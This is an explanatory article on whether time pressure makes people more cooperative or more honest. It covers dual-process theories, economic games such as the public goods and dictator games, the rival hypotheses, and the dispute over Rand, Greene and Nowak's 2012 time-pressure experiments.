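# Intuition, deliberation and time pressure: does deciding fast make people more cooperative or more honest?

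## What are dual-process theories, and how are they tested on social choices?

Dual-process theories divide human thinking into intuition, which is fast and takes little effort, and deliberation, which is slow and takes a lot. Psychologists developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, largely to explain mistakes in reasoning. In about the last two decades, researchers have applied them to social choices, meaning choices that affect someone besides the person choosing (Capraro, 2019, *The dual-process approach to human sociality*). They ask which kind of thinking leads people to cooperate, give money away or tell the truth.

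Researchers usually test these theories by hurrying some people, slowing others down, and comparing their choices. The method became popular after 2012, when David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published a set of experiments on contributions to a common pot. Some theories predict that haste makes people more generous and others that it makes them more selfish, and the experimental results also conflict.

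### Intuition and deliberation

An educated adult can answer some questions in a split second. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, gives the examples of working out half of $100, naming the city where the Statue of Liberty stands, and judging whether a toddler should drink beer. A well-known puzzle takes more thought. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents, and most people need a moment's checking to reach it. The puzzle is from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of such questions that researchers use to measure how much a person deliberates.

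The puzzle also illustrates the assumption behind most experiments on social choice, that an intuitive answer comes first and the person may then correct it by deliberating. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, call theories of this form default-interventionist and contrast them with theories in which the two processes run in parallel and compete. As Capraro argues, the experiments need only assume that a deadline makes intuitive responses more frequent and a compulsory wait makes deliberate ones more frequent, whichever response forms first.

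Evans and Stanovich define deliberation by two features. It relies on working memory, the small store in which people hold and handle information for a few seconds, and it allows hypothetical thinking, in which a person supposes something is true and works out the consequences. Intuition runs automatically and does not need working memory. It is typically fast, but speed does not define it, and Evans and Stanovich consider it a fallacy to infer that a response was intuitive because it was fast. They also stress that intuition is not always wrong and deliberation is not always right. These definitions don't imply that either one is more generous or more honest, so the question needs experiments.

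Some psychologists doubt that intuition and deliberation divide so cleanly. De Neys objects to what he calls exclusivity, the idea that intuition cannot produce certain responses, so that a person could, for example, be selfish only after deliberating. He finds no solid evidence for it in research on logic, morality or cooperation. *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (Forst and Glöckner, 2026) challenges the division itself. In its experiment, 128 people each made 60 choices between two stocks, using advice from four experts of differing reliability. About half were told to decide spontaneously and quickly, and the rest to reflect and take their time. The instructions changed decision times substantially, yet in both groups the same mathematical model, in which a person integrates all the advice in parallel, fitted most participants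 best. If social choices work the same way, an experiment with a deadline can still show how less thinking affects generosity, but it would not be comparing two separate faculties.

### The games and the tests of honesty

A useful test needs a choice in which self-interest conflicts with the interests of others and the answer is not obvious. According to De Neys, for example, nobody disputes that people can share intuitively with their own children. Researchers therefore mostly use anonymous games between strangers, with real money. Most are one-shot games, which people play only once, so cooperating cannot benefit them later through a returned favour or a good reputation.

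The most common test is the public goods game, in which each player keeps money or puts it into a common pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Horowitz and Michalaki, in *Social Heuristics Hypothesis*, compare the pot to a shared bank account and the dilemma to investing in clean energy, where people who invest nothing still enjoy the better environment. In the standard version, which Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) used in *Registered Replication Report*, four players receive $4 each and decide how much to contribute without knowing what the others do. The experimenter doubles the total and splits it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed.

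Each dollar a player contributes to the pot is doubled and split equally among the four players, so each gets 50 cents. The giver ends up 50 cents poorer, the other three players gain 50 cents each, and the group as a whole is a dollar richer. A player who starts with *e* and contributes *c* earns *e* − *c* + *m* × (the sum of all contributions), where *m* is the return to each player on every dollar contributed. Here *m* is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The game poses a dilemma whenever *m* is below 1, so that giving costs the giver money, but above 1 divided by the number of players, so that giving benefits the group.

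If every player gives either everything or nothing, the earnings come out as follows.

| Players who give their $4 | Each giver earns | Each player who keeps the $4 earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8 | – |
| 3 | $6 | $10 |
| 2 | $4 | $8 |
| 1 | $2 | $6 |
| 0 | – | $4 |

Each of the four players ends up with $8 if everyone gives and $4 if nobody does. But whatever the others do, a player gains $2 by keeping the money instead of giving it. Keeping it raises the player's total from $8 to $10 if the other three give, and from $2 to $4 if none of them do. A player who understands the rules and cares only about money therefore gives nothing.

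The prisoner's dilemma is the same conflict between two people. In its simplest form, each player can pay a cost, say $1, to give the other a larger benefit, say $2. If both pay, each ends up $1 ahead; if neither does, nothing changes; if only one pays, that player loses $1 and the other gains $2. Again, each player does better by not paying, whatever the other chooses, but this leaves the pair worse off.

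In the dictator game, one person decides how much money to give to a recipient who makes no choices. The giver does not have to guess how anyone else will behave, so the game measures altruism. The public goods game, in which people contribute to a common pot, measures cooperation instead. Contributors may be generous, or they may expect the others to contribute and want to do their share.

Researchers study honesty mainly with two tasks. In the die-roll task, a participant rolls a die, usually in private, reports the number, and is paid according to the report. The researcher cannot tell whether any one person lied. But a fair die shows each face about one time in six, so if a large group reports far too many of the best-paid numbers, some of its members must be lying. In the deception game, a sender has information that another participant lacks, and can gain by sending that person a false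 message about it. The researcher can usually identify each lie in this game. Lying about a die roll takes money from the experimenter, whom Capraro classes as an abstract victim, while lying in the deception game takes it from another participant, a concrete victim.

### How experimenters shift people towards intuition or deliberation

Researchers most often compare time pressure, which is meant to cut deliberation short, with forced delay, which is meant to make room for it. In the experiment by Bouwmeester and colleagues, participants first read the rules of the public goods game at their own pace. On the next screen, where they chose how much to contribute, one group read "You must make your decision in less than 10 seconds!" above a countdown timer. The other group was told to consider the decision carefully and wait at least 10 seconds. Other researchers have set deadlines of five seconds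 or delays of 20. As Isler and Yilmaz point out in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (2022), many of these studies have no third group with no time constraint. An "effect of time pressure" is therefore usually a difference between hurried and delayed participants, and either condition could be responsible for it.

Cognitive load is a second task that participants carry out while they choose. They may have to keep a string of digits in mind, or listen to a series of letters and press a button whenever a letter matches the one two before it. Isler and Yilmaz showed participants a small grid with dots in some of its cells, asked them a question, and then asked which grid they had seen. Deliberation by definition needs working memory, so if remembering the dots uses some of it, less remains for deliberating. Load can weaken deliberation but not strengthen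 it.

In ego-depletion experiments, participants do a task that demands self-control before they make the social choice. One example is the Stroop task, in which they name the colour of the ink while ignoring the word it spells (such as "red" in blue ink). The assumption is that self-control weakens with use, so a tired person is less able to override a first impulse. Researchers dispute whether this weakening happens.

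Induction is more direct because the experimenter asks participants to think intuitively or deliberately. In the recall version, participants write a paragraph about a time when following their intuition, or reasoning carefully, turned out well. In the emotion version, they read that "many people believe that emotion leads to good decision-making" and are told to rely on emotion when they answer. A comparison group gets the same instructions about reason. The assumption is that people can change how they think on request, and that they do so instead of guessing which choice the experimenter considers emotional.

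A few researchers instead apply weak electric currents or magnetic pulses to a brain region involved in planning and self-restraint. A few others use the two-response method, in which the same person answers once under time pressure or load and then again without either, to show who changes their mind and in which direction. A drawback of this method is that people may stick to their first answer just to be consistent.

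Evans and Stanovich describe manipulations like these as "designed to affect one type of processing while leaving the other intact". When applied to social choices, all these methods further assume that the manipulation shifts the balance between intuition and deliberation and changes nothing else that bears on the choice. A deadline that also made people misread the payoffs would violate this assumption, as would an appeal to emotion that also made them feel they ought to be kind. Much of the later dispute is about how well the various methods satisfy it.

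### Reading the results

Researchers usually express a contribution as a percentage of what the player could have given, and report the effect as the difference between two groups in percentage points. If hurried players give 55 percent of their money and delayed players give 50 percent, the difference is five percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval shows the margin of error around that difference. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true difference. When the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, and researchers say the result is not statistically significant.

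Participants don't always obey time limits. Software can block answers during the first 10 seconds, but it can't make anyone answer before a deadline. An intent-to-treat analysis keeps all participants in their randomly assigned groups, whether or not they obeyed the time limit. A compliant-only analysis drops those who missed the deadline or answered before the delay was over.

Analyzing only the participants who obeyed the time limit can create an effect where none exists. Suppose that half of all participants habitually decide fast and give 60 percent of their money, the other half decide slowly and give 40 percent, and time limits change nobody's contribution. Under a deadline, the slow half answer too late and are excluded, so the average contribution is 60 percent. In the delay group, everyone waits as instructed, so the average is 50 percent. The ten-point difference looks like an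 effect of time pressure, but it comes entirely from excluding the slow participants. This is a realistic risk, since Bouwmeester and colleagues cite earlier evidence that faster deciders tend to contribute more. An intent-to-treat analysis, which includes everyone, avoids this bias, but the more people ignore the instruction, the more it can understate the effect of deciding fast.

In preregistration, researchers publicly record their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before they collect data, so that they cannot later pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. In a registered replication report, a group of laboratories preregisters and repeats one earlier study using a common protocol. A journal editor approves the plans in advance, and the journal publishes all the results together, whatever the outcome.

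A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average can mislead if the results differ widely. Heterogeneity is variation between studies' results beyond what chance would produce, and researchers often report it as I², the share of the total variation that chance does not explain. If I² is near zero, the studies could all be measuring the same effect. If I² is 80 percent, most of the variation comes from real differences between the studies, in their methods or participants, and the average may not describe any of them.

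A result that is not statistically significant may mean that there is no effect, or only that the study was too small to detect one. The Bayes factor helps to separate these cases. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of no effect means the results are ten times as probable if time pressure does nothing as they are if it has an effect of the size the researchers specified. A value near 1 means the data hardly favour either hypothesis.

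## What do the rival theories predict when people must decide fast?

The two main theories in research on cooperation make opposite predictions about time pressure. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts that people in a hurry will contribute more, because they fall back on habits from daily life, where cooperating usually benefits them. The self-control account predicts that they will contribute less, because their first impulse is selfish and they give in to it. Researchers who study honesty have a similar disagreement about whether people in a hurry lie more or less, and some of them think the answer depends on whom the lie harms.

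### The social heuristics hypothesis

Rand and colleagues developed this hypothesis in papers published in 2012 and 2014 to explain why people make sacrifices to help strangers who can never return the help. Most people spend their days among colleagues, neighbours and shopkeepers whom they will see again. Anyone who cheats them risks losing their help and getting a bad name, so even a selfish person usually does better by cooperating. After enough repetition, cooperating becomes a heuristic, a rule of thumb that people apply without thinking. *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game* states the hypothesis more generally: people acting on intuition favour whatever has benefited them most on average in daily life, while people who deliberate look for what will benefit them most in the case at hand.

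In a one-shot game, the theory predicts that a hurried player will treat the game like an everyday interaction and contribute, while a player who stops to think will notice that nobody can return the favour and keep the money. As Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, the theory therefore implies that people have cooperative intuitions but selfish preferences. On this view, cooperating with a stranger is a kind of mistake that more thought would correct.

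The hypothesis predicts that time pressure will increase cooperation where selfishness pays, as in the one-shot public goods game. It also predicts no effect where cooperating can itself be the most profitable choice, as in a repeated game, because people who deliberate there have no reason to abandon the habit of cooperating. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand stresses that the claim is about particular circumstances and is not simply that intuition makes people cooperate. The second prediction distinguishes the hypothesis from simpler explanations. If time pressure merely made people careless with money, or kinder in general, contributions would rise in both kinds of game. A rise in both would therefore count against the hypothesis, as would a fall in one-shot games.

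Isler and colleagues also argue that if deliberation shows people that cooperating doesn't pay, cooperation should be lower among people who understand the game, have played such games before, or score well on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In their data, none of the three was associated with lower cooperation.

The hypothesis also applies to giving. Rand, Brescoll and colleagues (2016), in *Social heuristics and social roles*, argued that altruism may be intuitive for some people and not others. If daily life rewards altruism more in women than in men, women, but not men, should acquire the habit of giving. Time pressure in a dictator game would then make women give more but change men's giving little.

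### Bear and Rand's evolutionary model

In 2016 Adam Bear and David Rand used a mathematical model to explain how a habit that loses money in some situations can survive. In the model, it survives because stopping to think also lowers a person's payoff. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, restated the model and then loosened its assumptions.

Agents in the model meet in pairs. With probability 1 − *p* they play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where *c* is the cost of cooperating and *b* is the larger benefit to the other player. With probability *p* they play a game with future consequences, such as a repeated one. In real repeated games, an exploited player stops cooperating, which limits that player's losses and denies the exploiter later benefits. The model simplifies this by assuming that each player earns *b* − *c* if both cooperate and nothing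 otherwise.

An agent acting on intuition cannot tell the two games apart, so it either cooperates in both or defects (refuses to give up earnings) in both. An agent that deliberates learns which game it is playing but loses some earnings. The loss varies at random between zero and a maximum *d*, because stopping to think does little harm on an idle afternoon and a lot in an emergency. Each agent has a threshold *T* and deliberates whenever the loss is at or below it. Agents with higher earnings leave more descendants, and the question is which combination of intuitive response and threshold spreads.

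Consider an agent that cooperates by intuition. If it deliberates and finds itself in a repeated game, it cooperates anyway, and the thinking has gained it nothing. If it finds itself in a one-shot game, it defects instead and saves *c*. But it must choose whether to deliberate before it knows which game it is in, so the expected gain from deliberating is

*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × *c* = *c*(1 − *p*).

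Deliberating raises average earnings when it costs less than the cost of cooperating times the share of one-shot games, and lowers them when it costs more. The best threshold is therefore *T* = *c*(1 − *p*).

A similar calculation shows when the cooperative habit is worth having. Among others with the same habit, an agent that cooperates without thinking gains *b* − *c* from the habit in repeated games and loses *c* from it in one-shot games. Its expected gain is *p*(*b* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*c*, or *pb* − *c*. This is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/*b*, and if repeated games are rarer than that, only defectors survive.

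Bear and colleagues illustrate the model with *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1. With these values, the cooperative habit can sustain itself once repeated games make up more than a quarter of all interactions, and natural selection favours it from about 30 percent. Suppose the share is 60 percent. The agent then deliberates only when the payoff it must give up to do so is below 1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.4. Since that amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent deliberates in 40 percent of its interactions, giving up 0.2 on average for an expected saving of 0.4. It always cooperates in repeated games, and it cooperates in the 60 percent of one-shot games where it doesn't deliberate.

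If a deadline leaves this agent no time to deliberate, its cooperation rises from 60 to 100 percent in one-shot games and stays at 100 percent in repeated games. These are the two effects that the social heuristics hypothesis predicts.

*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) summarises Bear and Rand's result as showing that natural selection never favours the opposite pattern, in which agents use deliberation to override an impulse to defect. Deliberating could help a defector only by revealing that the game is repeated, and cooperating in a repeated game brings no benefit if the partner defects. In a population of defectors, deliberation therefore takes effort and brings no benefit.

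Bear and colleagues tested how much depends on the assumption that intuition is blind to the type of game and deliberation is infallible. They first let deliberation make mistakes, so an agent that deliberates can mistake a repeated game for a one-shot game, defect, and forfeit *b* − *c*. If deliberation is right 90 percent of the time and 75 percent of games are repeated, it saves 0.9 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.225 in one-shot games and loses 0.1 × 0.75 × 3 = 0.225 in repeated ones. If repeated games are any more common, the agent does best never to deliberate, and it cooperates with everybody. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* reaches a similar outcome through a different mechanism.

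If an agent can intuitively sense, though imperfectly, whether a game is one-shot or repeated, natural selection can favour one that cooperates by intuition only when the game seems repeated. Such an agent sometimes defects by mistake in repeated games, and deliberation corrects the mistake. The theory still predicts that deliberation reduces cooperation in one-shot games. For repeated games, it originally predicted that time pressure would have no effect, but with this change it predicts either no effect or less cooperation.

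In *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, published the same year as the original model, Myrseth and Wollbrant objected that the model leaves no room for altruists. An altruist wants to cooperate even when they know that a game is one-shot. In the model, doing so lowers the altruist's payoff by *c* each time, so anyone who defects even occasionally has more descendants, and the altruists die out. Myrseth and Wollbrant regard human altruism as an established fact, because people feel sympathy, take satisfaction in giving, and show activity in reward-related brain areas when they give to charity voluntarily. They conclude that the model cannot settle whether human cooperation is intuitive, because it excludes altruists from the start and altruists make up a large part of the population.

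Part of this objection can be answered within the model, which includes earnings but not motives. Bear and colleagues want to explain cooperation that brings no material return, and they look for the psychological mechanism behind it. That mechanism could be a warm feeling towards other people, which evolved because acting on it usually benefits the person who feels it. Someone who cooperates because of this feeling would still be sincerely kind.

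The model does rule out kindness that survives clear thinking, and on this point Myrseth and Wollbrant have the stronger argument. In the experiments of Isler and colleagues, people who had to wait before deciding still contributed about two-thirds of their money. Bear and colleagues allow for confused deliberators, who wrongly conclude that contributing earns them the most. Such confusion was common, and in the standard game only 44 percent of participants could identify the choice that would earn them the most. But confusion explains little of the contributions, because across the two versions of the game in the study, those who could identify that choice still contributed 6.1 of their 10 tokens on average, compared with 6.6 for those who could not.

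### The self-control account

In the self-control account, by contrast, the first impulse is selfish, and people behave well by restraining it. Psychologists and economists associated with this view include Stevens and Hauser, Moore and Loewenstein, and Achtziger and colleagues. The account resembles common ideas about dieting or saving, in which the tempting option is immediate and vivid, and the better one takes willpower.

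The self-control account still has to explain why people with time to think would hold back from taking money that nobody can make them return. Isler and colleagues attribute this restraint to strong reciprocity, a real preference for cooperating if others do, even if they lose by it overall. In weak reciprocity, people cooperate out of self-interest because they expect to gain by it later. *Is intuition really cooperative?* traces the idea of strong reciprocity to decades of experiments in which people in many countries cooperated in anonymous games played once, and even paid to punish those who did not. With this addition, the self-control account combines selfish intuitions with cooperative preferences, the reverse of the social heuristics hypothesis.

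Isler and colleagues measured the preference directly by asking participants how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group, from 0 to 10 tokens. In the standard public goods game, 63 percent were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others did. Only 2 percent would contribute nothing regardless of what the others gave. These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that people are fundamentally selfish and cooperate out of habit, because the question specifies what the others contribute and encourages reflection.

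The account predicts that time pressure will reduce contributions and, by the same reasoning, giving in the dictator game. A rise in either would count against it. Unlike its rival, it also predicts that haste will reduce cooperation in repeated games, because the impulse to take the money now does not depend on whether the game continues. But strong reciprocity implies that a conditional cooperator who expects the others to keep their money will, on reflection, keep hers too. Deliberation should therefore increase cooperation only among people who expect a fair amount of it from others.

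Isler and colleagues compared two versions of the game, with identical payoffs, to find where self-control should matter most. In the "provision" version, which is the standard game, each of the four players has 10 tokens and decides how many to put in the pot. This requires generosity, as giving blood does. In the "maintenance" version, the pot already holds 40 tokens and each player may withdraw up to 10, so cooperating requires restraint, as when people refrain from overusing antibiotics. Isler and colleagues expected selfish impulses to be stronger in the maintenance version, so if the self-control account is right, a deadline should reduce cooperation more there.

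The social heuristics hypothesis also predicts that a deadline will widen the gap between the two versions, but for a different reason. Hurried people would contribute more in the provision version, where the cooperative habit applies. Because both theories predict a wider gap, researchers need to check whether cooperation falls in one version or rises in the other to tell them apart.

### Honesty: Will, Grace and the victim

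*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019), a meta-analysis, examines whether people tend towards honesty or dishonesty when they have no time to think. It opens with the example of a customer who pays for a $3 cappuccino with a $5 note. The cashier mistakes it for a $20 note and hands back $17 in change, while the next person in the queue waits impatiently to order.

According to the "Will" hypothesis, honesty takes self-control because an honest customer has to resist the temptation to keep the money. Hurrying people, tiring them or loading their memory should therefore make them cheat more. According to the "Grace" hypothesis, an honest customer hands the money back without effort and cheating takes thought, so the same manipulations should make people cheat less. An effect opposite to the predicted one would count against either hypothesis.

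Köbis and colleagues review the case for intuitive honesty and the case for intuitive dishonesty. The argument for intuitive honesty is that a person always has the truth in mind but has to construct a lie. Experiments show that people respond faster when told to answer truthfully than when told to lie, and that brain regions involved in control are more active when people lie on instruction. The evidence for intuitive dishonesty is that impulsive students cheat more in their studies and employees drained of mental energy break more rules at work. Experiments that restrict deliberation have supported both views.

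Some of this evidence does not show whether people choose to lie when they are tempted. Participants told to lie have no temptation to resist, so their slow responses show that lies take effort to construct, but not whether people want to tell them. In the die-roll task, lying takes almost no effort because participants only have to report a better-paid number. The customer with too much change can keep it without speaking. The truth may therefore come to mind first while the money tempts people to lie, and a deadline would affect both the thought and the temptation. The evidence about impulsive students has a different weakness, because these students may differ from others in many ways besides how long they think.

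Köbis and colleagues proposed the social harm account to explain why experiments have produced conflicting results. In this account, intuition includes both a selfish pull towards profitable lies and a reluctance to hurt other people. If the loss falls on a research budget, only the selfish pull applies, so time pressure should increase lying. If it falls on another participant, the reluctance may cancel or outweigh the selfish pull, so time pressure should have no effect or reduce lying. The account would be wrong if time pressure increased lying just as much when the loss fell on another participant.

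Köbis and colleagues use the social heuristics hypothesis to explain people's reluctance to hurt others, treating a lie that takes money from another person as a failure to cooperate. The hypothesis does not explain why people would treat an abstract victim differently. Daily life also punishes people who steal from an employer or a shop, so a habit of fair dealing ought to protect budgets as well as individuals. Köbis and colleagues point to earlier work in which abstract victims aroused less guilt. This explanation is plausible, but it is about feelings towards victims and does not follow from what has worked in the past.

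### Capraro's self-preserving heuristics

Capraro has tried to explain all these choices with one theory, which has changed over time. His 2019 manuscript extends the social heuristics hypothesis to every one-shot game using the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only his or her own. Capraro proposes that people play a Nash equilibrium of the game in front of them when they deliberate, and a Nash equilibrium of its "real analogue", the corresponding situation in ordinary life, when they rely on intuition. The real analogue may be repeated where the laboratory game is not, and its payoffs may differ in size, though they keep almost the same order.

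In a one-shot public goods game, people who deliberate should reach the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. The game's real-life analogue is a repeated game, in which everyone can do well by contributing as long as the others do. If hurried people act as they have learned to in the repeated game, they should contribute more, as Rand and colleagues predicted. But repeated games generally have several equilibria, including one in which nobody ever contributes. The theory is therefore compatible with both generous and selfish intuitions unless it specifies in advance which equilibrium people have learned and what a given game's real-life analogue is.

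In 2024, Capraro published a different version, based on a meta-analysis, in which intuition favours a set of heuristics related to the instinct for self-preservation. Under these heuristics, people avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when doing so might bring harm on themselves), and dislike ending up with less than someone else, which is called disadvantageous inequality.

In this account, intuition is less kind than in the theory that people are nice before they think, because people spare others partly to stay out of trouble and have no heuristic for giving money to a passive stranger. The clear prediction is that hurried people will tell fewer lies that cost another participant money. When the money comes from the experimenter's budget, it is unclear whether a lie harms anyone in the relevant sense. The heuristics give no reason to expect hurried people to be more generous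 in the dictator game, and some reason to expect them to be less generous, since a large gift leaves the giver with less than the recipient. In the public goods game the heuristics conflict, because keeping the money deprives the other players, but contributing it exposes the giver to exploitation and to ending up with less than anyone else.

### The predictions side by side

The table shows how each theory predicts hurried participants will differ from delayed ones. A dash means the theory does not address the task. Some entries state what a theory implies for tasks its proponents did not emphasise.

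| Theory | One-shot public goods game | Games where cooperating pays | Dictator game | Lying, abstract victim | Lying, concrete victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social heuristics hypothesis | More cooperation | No effect (less, if intuition can read the situation) | More giving, where daily life has rewarded it | – | – |
| Self-control account | Less cooperation | Less cooperation | Less giving | More lying | More lying |
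| Will | – | – | – | More lying | More lying |
| Grace | – | – | – | Less lying | Less lying |
| Social harm account | – | – | – | More lying | No effect, or less lying |
| Capraro's self-preserving heuristics (2024) | Unclear | Unclear | No more giving | Unclear | Less lying |

Defenders of the social heuristics hypothesis could explain in several ways why an experiment found no effect of time pressure in a one-shot public goods game. In Bear and Rand's model, if 90 percent of games are repeated, the threshold in the earlier example falls to 0.1, and an agent deliberates in only one interaction in ten even without a deadline. A perfectly effective deadline would then raise its one-shot cooperation from 90 to 100 percent. An ordinary deadline would raise it by less, and a small experiment could easily miss the difference. Isler and colleagues add that when delayed participants already contribute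 about two-thirds of their money, hurried ones have little room to contribute more. But the explanation from the model needs an independent estimate of how often people's daily dealings are repeated, because otherwise a defender can choose *p* after seeing the result.

Differences between people could also explain why a study finds no average effect. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* explains that the hypothesis allows for intuitive defectors, people who have learned from experience that cooperating is foolish. A sample with enough of them would show no average effect. The theory is more testable if researchers measure people's experience or trust beforehand and predict who will respond to the deadline. But it can fit almost any result if researchers bring in these differences only afterwards to explain a failed replication.

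*Rethinking spontaneous giving* suggests that people need a minimum of thought to recognise that a strange laboratory game resembles a familiar situation. Under extreme time pressure they can't do this and act selfishly. With a little more time they apply their cooperative habit, and with more time still they see through the game and become selfish again. Cooperation would then follow an inverted U as thinking time increases. The idea is coherent and accounts for the selfish behaviour that the paper reports under extreme pressure. But it allows a deadline to increase cooperation, decrease it or leave it unchanged, depending on where the deadline falls on the curve. The proposal will be hard to refute until someone specifies how many seconds of thinking time mark each change in behaviour.

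The self-control account is easier to disprove, because it predicts the direction of the effect for every task in the table. Isler and colleagues defend it by combining it with its rival. They suggest that cooperative habits and selfish impulses may coexist and cancel out, and that expectations and strong reciprocity drive most cooperation. This combined theory predicts a small average effect or none. It can't predict the direction of an effect in a new game until researchers know which intuition the game brings out, and Isler and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet specify this. The theory can still be tested, because it predicts that contributions will follow people's stated preferences and their expectations of others in every version of the game.

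Will and Grace are the easiest theories of honesty to refute, because both predict that time pressure affects lying whoever the victim is. They differ only on the direction of the effect. The social harm account predicts no effect when the victim is concrete, but a null result is weak support because a weak experiment would produce one too. Support for the account therefore depends on finding more lying under time pressure when the victim is abstract, and a reliable difference between the two kinds of victim.

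Defenders of any theory in the table can also attribute a null result to a deadline too long to stop people from thinking. Isler and colleagues suspected this when a ten-second limit made no difference, because participants' reports suggested that they still had time to deliberate. They then preregistered a second experiment to test the theories again with a five-second limit, and found a small effect that went against the social heuristics hypothesis.

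## What did the first time-pressure experiments on cooperation find?

In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, published in *Nature* in September 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak reported ten studies and concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them greedier. Only Studies 6 and 7 used a time limit. Critics concentrated on those two because Rand and colleagues excluded the people who missed the 10-second limit, about half of those given it.

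### The ten studies

Study 1 had no time limit. Rand and colleagues recruited 212 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each played the four-person public goods game once, with 40 cents to keep or contribute, while the software recorded how long they took to decide. Faster deciders contributed more. For Studies 2 to 5, the team analysed previously unused decision times from its own earlier laboratory experiments, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and several repeated games. Faster deciders again cooperated more in the first round of each.

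These correlations can't show that haste causes generosity, since people who find a choice easy also tend to make it quickly. The pattern also appeared in repeated games, where the social heuristics hypothesis predicts no effect of haste, and this counts slightly against the hypothesis.

In Study 6, Rand and colleagues tested whether deciding quickly caused people to contribute more. They randomly assigned 680 more people on Mechanical Turk either to decide within 10 seconds or to wait at least 10. Those who followed the instruction took about 7 seconds on average under time pressure and about 35 under forced delay, though a few very slow people may account for much of the second figure. The hurried group contributed more. Study 7 repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 211 college students, who had $4 each instead of 40 cents, and the hurried students again contributed more.

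Studies 8 and 9 induced intuition or deliberation by asking participants to write about a past experience. One group wrote about a time when intuition had worked out well or careful reasoning had worked out badly, and the other wrote about the reverse. In Study 8, which had 343 participants, the first group contributed more. In Study 9, it did so only among people who said they had never taken part in a similar study. Study 10 looked at decision times again, and the link between speed and giving varied with how cooperative participants considered the people they dealt with in daily life.

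Studies 8 and 9 used writing tasks with no deadline, so the later dispute over excluding participants who missed the deadline doesn't affect them. But someone who has just written a paragraph praising intuition may guess what result the experimenter wants. The case that deciding fast makes people cooperate therefore depended on Studies 6 and 7.

### Study 7, analysed two ways

In both experiments, Rand and colleagues analyzed only the participants who followed the timing instructions. Among these participants in Study 7, hurried students contributed 15.31 percentage points more than delayed students, or about 61 cents of the $4. When Bouwmeester and colleagues included everyone, the difference fell to 8.6 points, or about 34 cents, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.84 to 19.00 points.

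With the latecomers included, the best single estimate from these data was still a rise of 8.6 points, which is not small. But the interval ran from a slight fall in contributions to a rise of nearly a fifth of the money, so a study of this size could not distinguish a large effect from no effect.

The 8.6-point estimate is an average over the whole hurried group, only half of whom met the deadline. A defender of the original finding could argue that the deadline changed the behaviour of only that half, which would make the effect among them about 17 points, slightly more than Rand and colleagues first reported. But a student who takes 12 seconds after reading an instruction to be quick has probably been hurried too, in which case the effect on those who met the deadline must be smaller than 17 points. Doubling the estimate also doubles the uncertainty, widening the interval to roughly −4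 to 38 points.

### The exchange in *Nature*

Tinghög, Andersson, Bonn and their co-authors published the objection in June 2013, in *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*. They argued that the result was an artefact of the exclusions, because dropping slow people from only one of the two groups leaves different kinds of people in each. They had also run five new experiments, with about 2,500 people in three countries, in which more participants met the time limit. None showed an effect of time pressure.

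In *Rand et al. reply*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2013) reanalysed Studies 6 and 7 as their critics had suggested. With all participants included, neither experiment showed a significant difference on its own, but the two combined did. Rand and colleagues concluded that the effect was not an artefact.

Pooling can turn two inconclusive results in the same direction into a significant one because a larger sample narrows the interval. If two experiments each found a difference of 8.6 points with Study 7's margin of about 10.4 points either way, both intervals would include zero. Combining them would leave the estimate at 8.6 but divide the margin by the square root of two, to about 7.4, so the interval would run from about 1.2 to 16 and exclude zero.

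The reply by Rand and colleagues did answer the strongest form of the charge, that the exclusions had produced the entire difference, because some difference remained when the excluded people were put back in. It was a weaker defence of the general claim. Rand and colleagues chose to pool after they had seen both results and after critics had attacked them, so the significant result is less convincing than one from a planned analysis. A positive result in about 900 people also does not explain why 2,500 others, more of whom decided in time, showed no effect. Tinghög and colleagues went further than their data on one point, since a failed replication cannot show why the original study got its result. Chance could have produced part of that result, whatever the exclusions did. But Tinghög and colleagues had more evidence on the practical question of whether a deadline makes people cooperate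 more.

### Fifteen studies pooled

In their reply, Rand and colleagues also cited a much bigger analysis, *Social heuristics shape intuitive cooperation*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2014. It combined all 15 cooperation experiments with time pressure that the team had run over two years, covering 6,910 decisions. Including every experiment was the best feature of the analysis, because researchers who publish only their successes will overstate an effect. On average, time pressure increased cooperation.

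The effect varied a good deal around the average, partly over time. Among American workers on Mechanical Turk, it had shrunk since Study 6 and eventually disappeared. Rand and colleagues attributed the decline to experience. They argued that people who play many one-shot games learn that cooperating in them doesn't pay, so their habit of cooperating weakens. When they surveyed American workers on the site in April 2013, the median respondent reported having already taken part in 10 public goods games.

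A more mundane explanation is that the first estimate was too high. Results striking enough to publish in a leading journal are often inflated by chance, so later studies of the same thing tend to find smaller effects. This would produce a decline even if experience made no difference.

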